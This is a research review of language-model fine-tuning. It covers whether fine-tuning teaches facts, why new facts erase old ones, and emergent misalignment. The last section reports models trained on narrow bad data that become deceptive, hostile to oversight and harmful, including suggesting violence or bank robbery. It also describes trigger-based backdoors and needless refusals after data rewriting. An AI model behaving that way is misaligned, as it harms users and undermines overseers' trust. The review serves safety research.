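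Sixty or 240 examples aren't enough for every task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. Some tasks improved with as few as 50 examples, while others hardly improved until the model had seen many more. More data rarely lowered the score. The model's accuracy before training didn't predict how much data a task needed. A better predictor was whether the examples the model was least sure of changed its parameters in similar directions. EntityQuestions may need so little data because all its questions call for a short name or phrase that the model often already stores.

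### Can fine-tuning add facts?

The study by Gekhman and colleagues and both studies by Ye and colleagues support the view that fine-tuning on short factual questions mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. They are weaker evidence that this fine-tuning can't add new knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues' models memorized thousands of unknown answers, but the test contained no questions about those facts, so we don't know whether the models could use them when a question was worded differently.

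A model can memorize a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving facts such as birth date, birthplace and university. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

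When each person had only one biography, the models could memorize the text but answered almost none of the new questions. Larger models, longer pre-training and different fine-tuning settings didn't help. Accuracy rose substantially when pre-training included several versions of each biography, with different wording or sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity to find out why. A model trained on several versions of each biography stored almost all of a person's details with the name, while a model trained on a single version spread them over the other words of the text. The second model could continue a familiar biography but had trouble with questions, which supply only the name. Training on several versions for some people also helped the model answer questions about people who had just one, which suggests that it learned a better way of storing facts in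 general.

Another solution was to include questions in pre-training. Models trained on all the biographies together with questions about half the people answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when each biography appeared in only one version. Allen-Zhu and Li advise introducing varied wording and questions during pre-training, because waiting until fine-tuning is often too late. Their experiments show how a model can learn usable facts, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning can teach them.

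In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro for 40 passes on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its original training data ended. One article gave the heat index recorded in a Philippine town on a particular day. The model correctly answered only 11% of questions about such facts.

The format of the training data was a large part of the problem. In about 4,000 further runs, the researchers taught models between 20 and 4,000 facts. Question-answer pairs were among the most effective formats, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the least effective. Numbers were harder to teach than categories. Models that could state a new fact when asked directly were still generally poor at using it in multi-step reasoning.

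Repeating a fact in different words also helps. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), a Llama model learned facts about companies, with one to six paraphrases of each fact. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases and began to level off at about three.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that this benefit depends on the model and the training settings. A model trained only on the original text improved for about 20 repetitions, and then its performance fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. Paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed a model with 1 billion.

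Large batches, which mix in more general text at each step, prevented most of the same decline without paraphrases. Much of the benefit of paraphrases in that experiment may therefore come from preventing overfitting. Allen-Zhu and Li's models were far smaller and gained greatly from varied wording, so size can't be the only factor. Those models were trained only on biographies, whereas a model already trained on a large body of text may have less to learn about how to store a fact.

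## Why does learning new answers damage old ones, and can this be prevented?

Gekhman and colleagues' model lost correct answers as it memorized new ones, but their experiments didn't establish why. Researchers have proposed three explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of damage.

- **Habit.** Fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every question, whether or not it knows the answer, so it learns to answer without relying on what it has stored. If so, all unknown facts should do about the same harm, whatever they are about.
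- **Capacity.** A model has a limited number of parameters, and new facts may push out old ones. The damage should then affect everything the model knows and grow with the number of new facts.
- **Interference.** A model represents similar things in similar ways, so a change in how it responds to one name also changes how it responds to names like it. The damage should be worst for facts that resemble the new ones.

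### Invented towns and random identifiers

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, all from EntityQuestions. Accuracy on well-known facts held out of training peaked at 93% within the first two passes, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy on facts it knew less reliably fell more, from about 64% to 43%. When they trained only on the known facts, accuracy on the held-out well-known facts ended at 95.8%.

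Next, the model learned which countries various made-up places were in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The countries were real but randomly assigned, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million invented names, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, whether there were a thousand or a million.

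This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 based on later work. At 2 bits, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits. Picking one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million facts need under 8 million bits, or about 0.3% of the total. Even if the model were already full, making room for them shouldn't cause a 39-point drop. The identifiers would also need as much room as the names.

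The evidence against the habit explanation is weaker. Both sets gave the model the same practice at answering questions about unfamiliar places, and Kaplan and colleagues argue that a purely behavioural explanation can't easily account for the difference. But a model can distinguish identifiers from town names, so it could have learned to guess only when a name looks like that of a town. This would harm only its answers about real towns.

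They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

| New names | Cosine with real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
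|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

### From Bergadena to Milan

To explain this pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's knowledge as an associative memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each possible answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory $W$ is a sum over the stored facts, and it gives each answer a score:

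$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new fact, with key $k_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the scores for an old subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions for the new subject. The first product is the same for every old subject, so the second, which is the overlap between the new key and the old one, determines which old facts the step affects.

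Suppose the model gives Milan a score of 5 for Italy and 3 for Greece. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 3. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 2.1, to 5.1, and the model answers that Milan is in Greece. If the new place is an identifier with an overlap of 0.1, Milan's score for Greece rises only to 3.3.

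With many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel. What remains grows with $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $m_h$ is the old answer's lead over its nearest rival, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Facts with a small lead are easier to lose, which would explain why the less reliably known facts suffered more.

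Kaplan and colleagues use this formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but with their own cosines it gets one comparison wrong. A million identifiers with an average cosine of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 invented names can't give more than 10,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, while the names caused a loss of 10.3. This may be because much of the 0.45 comes from features shared by almost any input, which perhaps shouldn't count toward the overlap. The experiments give stronger support to the idea that similarity affects forgetting than to this formula.

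### Guessing at unfamiliar questions

The best evidence for the habit explanation comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that when a model can't recall the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still lower its loss by learning what those answers tend to be. It then makes the same "blind guess" on unfamiliar test questions.

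In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were B half the time and C the other half. On these unfamiliar questions, a model that can't tell which answer is right has a loss of 1.39 if it gives all four letters equal probability, but 0.69 if it divides the probability equally between B and C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

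In a similar experiment with TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. The model then gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model's rate of declining no longer depended on familiarity. The first model had therefore learned which kind of question to decline, not just how often to decline.

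These results are compatible with those of Kaplan and colleagues. The model couldn't answer Kang's unfamiliar questions before fine-tuning, so there was no stored answer to damage, whereas it had reliably answered Kaplan's held-out questions. A model can learn to guess on unfamiliar questions and also lose facts it already knew through interference.

### When every answer of one kind is unknown

Training can also damage known facts before the model has memorized many new ones. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through further pre-training, then fine-tuned it on questions about the four attributes. In each variant, all the questions about one attribute concerned the 1,000 people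 it had not been taught about. They then tested the model on known people who were not in the fine-tuning data and on real facts from Wikidata.

| Attribute with only unknown answers | Birth year | Death year | Subject | University | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth year | **25.2%** | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 52.1% | **32.2%** | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
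| Subject | 53.9% | 62.7% | **24.4%** | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | **17.9%** | 14.3% |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by at least half, while accuracy on the other three fell only slightly, probably because the training data still included known answers for them.

Dang and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute. When they kept the remaining known facts, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts, even a few unknown ones caused a sharp drop. A small group of questions that are all unknown can therefore do more harm than a larger group that mixes known and unknown answers. But removing the known facts also removes all practice at recalling that attribute. Training a model with no questions about the attribute would show how much of the drop comes from missing practice.

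The models made only three passes through the data, but the researchers imply that learning most of the unknown facts takes about 20. The damage therefore can't depend entirely on memorizing new facts. This finding fits the habit explanation better than Kaplan's results do.

Other results from the same study look more like interference. In a set of reasoning tasks, the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. For example, one training question asked whether someone's birth year was odd, and a similarly worded test question asked whether it was even. Averaged across the tasks, performance fell 16.6% on test questions with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording.

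### Are the old facts erased or hidden?

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

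To check whether the facts were still there, the researchers briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the people it had learned about earlier, then tested it on the other half. It got nearly 100% right when retraining started from the model at step 150, and 96% when it started from the model at the end of training. The retraining data contained none of the tested facts, so the model must still have stored almost all of them.

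Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that such facts can come back without retraining on old material. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on randomly assigned facts about invented people. The model's recall of old facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

They explain this with a small associative memory like Kaplan's. The model first learns that the new facts' answers come from a separate set from the old ones. This shifts its internal states in one direction, for old and new subjects alike, and makes the new answers more likely. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift interferes, and training mostly reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

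The shift resembles Kang's blind guess, since the model tends to give the answers that new questions usually have. It also harms recall of old facts, because their representations overlap with those of the new ones. Habit and interference may therefore be partly the same process.

In a second run, the new facts were about the makers of real products, and recall of the old facts never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift stayed useful because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer. Removing the largest component of each weight update restored most of the old facts in both runs, but made the model worse at recalling the new ones. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

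Researchers agree less about which part of the model is responsible. Dang and colleagues found that training on unknown facts made the model pay less attention to the name in the question, and that keeping the output of the attention layers close to its original values reduced the damage. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rapid loss of old facts in a small model whose attention patterns hardly changed, and in a network without attention. A change in attention may therefore add to the damage, but it isn't necessary for it.

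### Stopping early and leaving out unknown facts

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model learns many unknown facts. In Kaplan's main experiment, that meant stopping after one or two passes, when accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%.

Knowing when to stop is harder with ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca and tested it on 229 facts it had recalled reliably beforehand. Accuracy was 86.9% after the third pass, 80.3% after the fourth and 79.5% after the fifth. A developer monitoring the quality of the model's responses, as developers normally do, would have stopped after the fourth pass, when most of the damage had already happened. Palit's results suggest another risk, because recall of old facts can be lowest early in training.

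Leaving out the unknown facts works well for well-known facts (the 95.8% result), but training only on well-known facts cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 4 or 5%. The mixture with unknown facts left it at about 14%. Developers also have to test what the model knows before they can filter the training data.

If the unknown facts have to stay, their place in the training order affects how much damage they do. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and used known ones for the last 20% of the data. It did almost as well on questions about the invented people as a model trained only on known facts, and better than one trained on the same data in random order. Mixing in old material throughout training helped less in Zucchet's experiments. It reduced how much old knowledge the model had lost by the end, but didn't prevent the initial drop.

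### Training only part of the model

Kaplan and colleagues also froze parts of the model, so training could change only the rest. Attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers process each word separately and are thought to store many facts.

| Parts trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
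| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| One part of the feed-forward layers ("gate" and "up") | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Another part of them ("down") | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Everything, on known facts only | not included | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts because it almost completely stopped the model from learning new ones. The rows in between show the same trade-off, so the method suits developers who want to teach a format or style rather than new facts.

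The paper is inconsistent about how well this works. According to one appendix, training the whole attention block didn't prevent forgetting, and training had to be limited to a single part of the block. This contradicts the 93.1% in the table, so it's worth testing the method on any other model before using it there.

Zheng and colleagues froze the model's bottom layers instead. This raised accuracy on questions about the earlier people from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried reached at most 22%. The model still could not use much of its stored knowledge, since brief retraining had recovered 96%.

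### Keeping predictions close to an earlier copy

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts but penalizes it for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a copy, and then continued training on known and unknown facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p^{(\tau)}_{\text{model}}\big)$$

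$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the second term is averaged over the positions in the text. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy's word probabilities and the model's. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. The temperature $\tau$ sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the comparison. It was 0.5, which sharpens them.

With this loss, the model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary training. Accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak instead of 15. Methods that limit changes to the parameters reached only 80.4% to 83.4% on held-out facts.

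The formula suggests how a model can learn a new answer and still stay close to the copy. In the simpler case where $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 1, the loss on a single question is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the copy's and full certainty in the new answer. If the copy gives Bergadena a 2% chance of being in Greece and a 60% chance of being in Italy, the loss is lowest at 51% for Greece and 30% for Italy. Greece is then the most likely answer, so the fact counts as learned, but the model is far less certain than ordinary training would make it. A test that samples answers at random, instead of taking the most likely one, might therefore show a larger drop in accuracy on new answers.

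The penalty also worked when it covered only the copy's 76 most likely words at each position, but not when it covered 76 random ones. This supports the interference explanation, since the likely words include competing answers that could become more likely than the stored one.

The results on Alpaca were similar. The middle column gives the share of responses that another language model preferred to reference answers, and the last column gives accuracy on held-out facts at the end of training.

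| Training on Alpaca | Responses preferred | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The preference scores come from only 200 instructions and vary by 1 or 2 points between runs, so self-distillation's lead over ordinary training on this measure is weak evidence of a real difference.

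### Rewriting answers to fit what the model knows

Another approach changes the training answers so they contain only information the model can already recall. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Their method, Recall Rewrite, uses the test described earlier to find claims the model can't recall consistently. A stronger language model then rewrites each answer without those claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

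They applied it to 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the result. Qwen could recall 79% of the claims that required knowledge. They compared this with ordinary training and two existing methods, FLAME and UNIT. FLAME replaces the answers to factual questions with the model's own, and UNIT removes claims that the model assigns a low probability. The first three columns of results cover biographies of 500 people, and the last covers descriptions of 500 other entities.

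| Training answers | People declined | Supported claims | Share supported | Share supported, other entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| Model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed (UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to about 2,000, but also halved the supported ones. Much of the gain came from the model declining to describe half the people. UNIT improved accuracy less but kept almost all the supported claims. FLAME didn't help, probably because the model's own answers contain false claims too.

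Becker and colleagues also tested refusals on three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. With Recall Rewrite, the model declined more of the unanswerable questions, rising from 57% to 64%, 44% to 66%, and 51% to 79%. But needless refusals, inferred from the published figures, also rose, from 12% to 23%, 12% to 27%, and 24% to 47% of answerable questions. The share of correct decisions about whether to answer changed by less than 4 points on each set. As happened when Luo and colleagues added abstentions to training data, the model declined many more questions but did not get much better at choosing which ones to decline.

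The average score on four general tests of coding, maths, following instructions and truthfulness fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. The whole loss on the instruction-following test came from the model refusing 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, where the model had little to get wrong.

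## Can a narrow set of questions and answers change a model's behaviour elsewhere?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know can make it worse at recalling other facts. Fine-tuning it on bad answers can also make it give harmful or hostile answers on subjects the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Researchers call this second effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is, roughly, one that acts against the interests of the people it is supposed to help.

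Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. About 20% of its answers to eight test questions were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues had picked those questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, 6% of the model's answers were misaligned.

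### Bad advice

Later studies got stronger effects from ordinary questions and answers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) introduced datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, with 6,000 examples each for finance and sports. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. Coherence matters here because a model damaged by fine-tuning can also produce incoherent answers that look misaligned.

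*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended this to eight subjects, including law, careers, maths and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions per subject, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

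Training on subtly wrong answers led to slightly more misaligned responses than training on obviously wrong ones. The difference may come from the scoring, because training on obviously wrong answers led to more absurd or satirical responses, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues makes the comparison with good answers more systematic. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which have a control with the same questions and good answers. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, the shift is

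$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to 100%.

| Behaviour | Harmful answers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| False statements | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to human oversight | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
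| Flattery and false agreement | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 |

This is good evidence that the content of the answers causes the shift, rather than the subject or fine-tuning in general. The main exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275. The secure-code control shares few questions with its harmful counterpart.

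The models differed enormously, from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The low score doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B resists the effect, because it may not have learned the bad behaviour in the first place. Two of the harmful datasets directly taught false statements and flattery, and on those behaviours the model shifted by 0.000 and −0.001. (These checks use only 23 and 71 questions, but the other models mostly shifted a lot.)

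### How the spread depends on what the model learned

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on Turner and colleagues' medical and sports data. They compared the rate of unsafe answers in the trained subject, $p_{\text{in}}$, with the rate in another subject, such as cooking or home repairs, $p_{\text{out}}$. The two rates roughly followed

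$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of subjects. With made-up values of $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a model that gives unsafe answers to 20% of medical questions gives them to about 5% of questions in the other subject. At 50% the figure is 16%, and at 90% it is 51%.

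Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation (which discourages large parameter changes) mostly moved models along the same line. These adjustments reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the bad behaviour. The line was less reliable for models left out of the fit, typically accounting for 67% of the variation in their unsafe answers. The test topics were also all types of advice, so this is milder than spread from car repairs to bank robbery.

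Training only the last three layers made unsafe answers spread less steeply than training only the first three, in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, for example, $\beta$ was 0.37 instead of 0.63.

### Harmless answers that suggest a speaker

Harmless answers can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 208 examples with outdated names for birds. On subjects unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century. Another of their datasets has 90 examples that are individually innocuous but together suggest the speaker is Hitler.

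Some of their datasets tie the change in behaviour to a trigger. In one, 400 questions about food include dates, and the answers favour Israeli dishes when the year is 2027 but other dishes when it is earlier. The resulting slant towards Israel appeared when a question was dated 2027, and also when it was dated 2028, a year not in the training data.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested data closer to what a company might use. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, defensible answers that leaned either right or left, and forbade any mention of parties or politicians. They then asked questions on ten other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had a language model score the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The right-leaning data moved the average score 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning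 data moved it 0.17 to the left. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved it 0.15 to the left.

The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, at 0.04 and 0.09. On an external opinion survey that needs no judge, GPT-4.1's score moved in the expected directions, but only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.01 in one case and 0.07 in the other. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

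Graham and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with putting five of the training examples in the prompt. The prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but much less of it on other topics. They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies the shift's spread to other topics, but the comparison is weak because the prompt contained only five examples, while fine-tuning used 200, each seen four times.

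The wording of an answer can matter as well as its content. One dataset gave accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model trained on it pushed back less against dangerous delusions, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.58, and scored 0.48 higher for credulity about health. The credulity result probably overstates the change in the model's beliefs, because the credulity score also rose by 0.27 on control questions about topics such as jigsaw puzzles. The judge may have been reacting partly to the style.

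People are poor at predicting such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers tried to pick the behaviour each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a language model. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest.

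### Which properties of the data matter?

The stated purpose of an answer can matter more than the answer itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for educational purposes, and this model did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code suggests a malicious or careless author when the user wanted working software, but not when a teacher has asked for an example of a security flaw.

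Inoculation prompting uses the same idea as a remedy. It adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the behaviour becomes a response to that request. In one experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, this cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3%. But suitable prompts could still bring back much of the behaviour, so the model may have learned to misbehave only under certain prompts.

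The share of bad examples also matters, but the share needed to cause misalignment depends on the subject. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. For health advice, 25% bad answers were enough to cause mild misalignment, while code needed 75%. Below those levels the tests detected no misalignment, but a component of the model's internal activity that the researchers associate with misalignment had already risen when 5% of the answers were bad. Passing the tests at a low share is therefore weak evidence that the bad examples had no effect.

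Bad examples from any one of the eight subjects were enough to change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so they don't need to be varied. Good answers on other subjects should matter more, because only they penalise a model for spreading the bad behaviour. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed from the original on all ten topics, while the right-leaning model still differed on only two. A better test would keep the number of good examples fixed and vary how many subjects they cover.

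Good examples can also reduce misaligned answers when they come after the bad ones. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples per step. Secure code cut the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

Training on safe answers may repair a model less than it appears to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write safe answers to Turner and colleagues' 6,000 financial questions, then alternated between training on the safe and risky versions. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and further risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. It would be useful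 to check Wang and colleagues' result for the same effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on chemistry answers that people had written for an online forum. Even the highest-voted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the lowest-voted ones. Why the highest-voted answers had this effect is unclear, because a high vote doesn't guarantee that an answer is safe, and forum answers also differ in style from a chatbot's.

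### Why does the model learn the broader rule?

A model trained only on bad medical advice has the same loss whether it has learned "give bad medical advice" or "give bad advice", so the data alone don't determine which rule it learns. The same is true when a passage contains a single date and a model can answer a "when" question without reading the passage. In both cases, training tends to favour whatever is easier to learn. A shortcut such as picking the first date stops working outside the data that allowed it, so the model can do less than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, the learned rule applies far outside the training data, so training changes behaviour that the developers didn't intend to change.

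The remedies differ for the same reason. Questions that correct a shortcut, because the shortcut fails on them, can come from the same reading task, but a model cannot learn from medical questions to limit its bad advice to medicine.

One explanation is that a general trait is easier to learn than a narrow rule. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-parameter model on the risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Lower training loss generally went with more misalignment. When one run had a lower loss than another, it never scored more than about 2 points out of 100 better on their 320 questions about harmfulness. However, they varied little besides the schedule, and Mukherjee and colleagues' results with the last three layers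 suggest that training can produce somewhat narrower solutions.

The timing seems to count against this explanation, because if models learn the narrow behaviour first, the broad rule can't simply be the easier one to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and only two models became misaligned with both seeds. When misalignment appeared, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before it became detectable. They conclude that misalignment comes from training for too long and that stopping early usually avoids it. Part of the delay may occur because early misalignment is too slight to detect. On a curve like Mukherjee and colleagues', the spread stays small until the model has learned the trained behaviour well.

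Another explanation is that fine-tuning on bad advice brings out a character the model learned in pre-training. Pre-training text includes villains, cranks and sarcastic advisers, and making the model more likely to act like one of them lowers its loss on bad advice. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character by breaking GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components. The component that best controlled misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models from the others.

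Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning behaved similarly, and some mentioned a "bad boy" persona before answering. These models received only a score for each answer, so they can't have picked up the trait by imitating text from a misaligned model. This is strong evidence that such characters contribute to the effect. It doesn't identify a single character, because several components related to sarcasm also changed the models' behaviour, and no one component reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model.

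The two explanations are compatible, since a character that already exists could explain why the general trait is easy to learn. A third possibility is that fine-tuning just weakens the model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that alignment declined more in models that were better aligned at the start, although those models also had more alignment to lose. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after supervised fine-tuning of a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

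The model's state before fine-tuning also helps determine which questions are affected. Zhang and colleagues predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions from the model's internal activity on those questions before it was fine-tuned on bad advice. The more similar the model's representations of a test question and the training questions were, the more similarly those questions changed. This resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar place names, and it may explain why a misaligned model still answers many questions normally.

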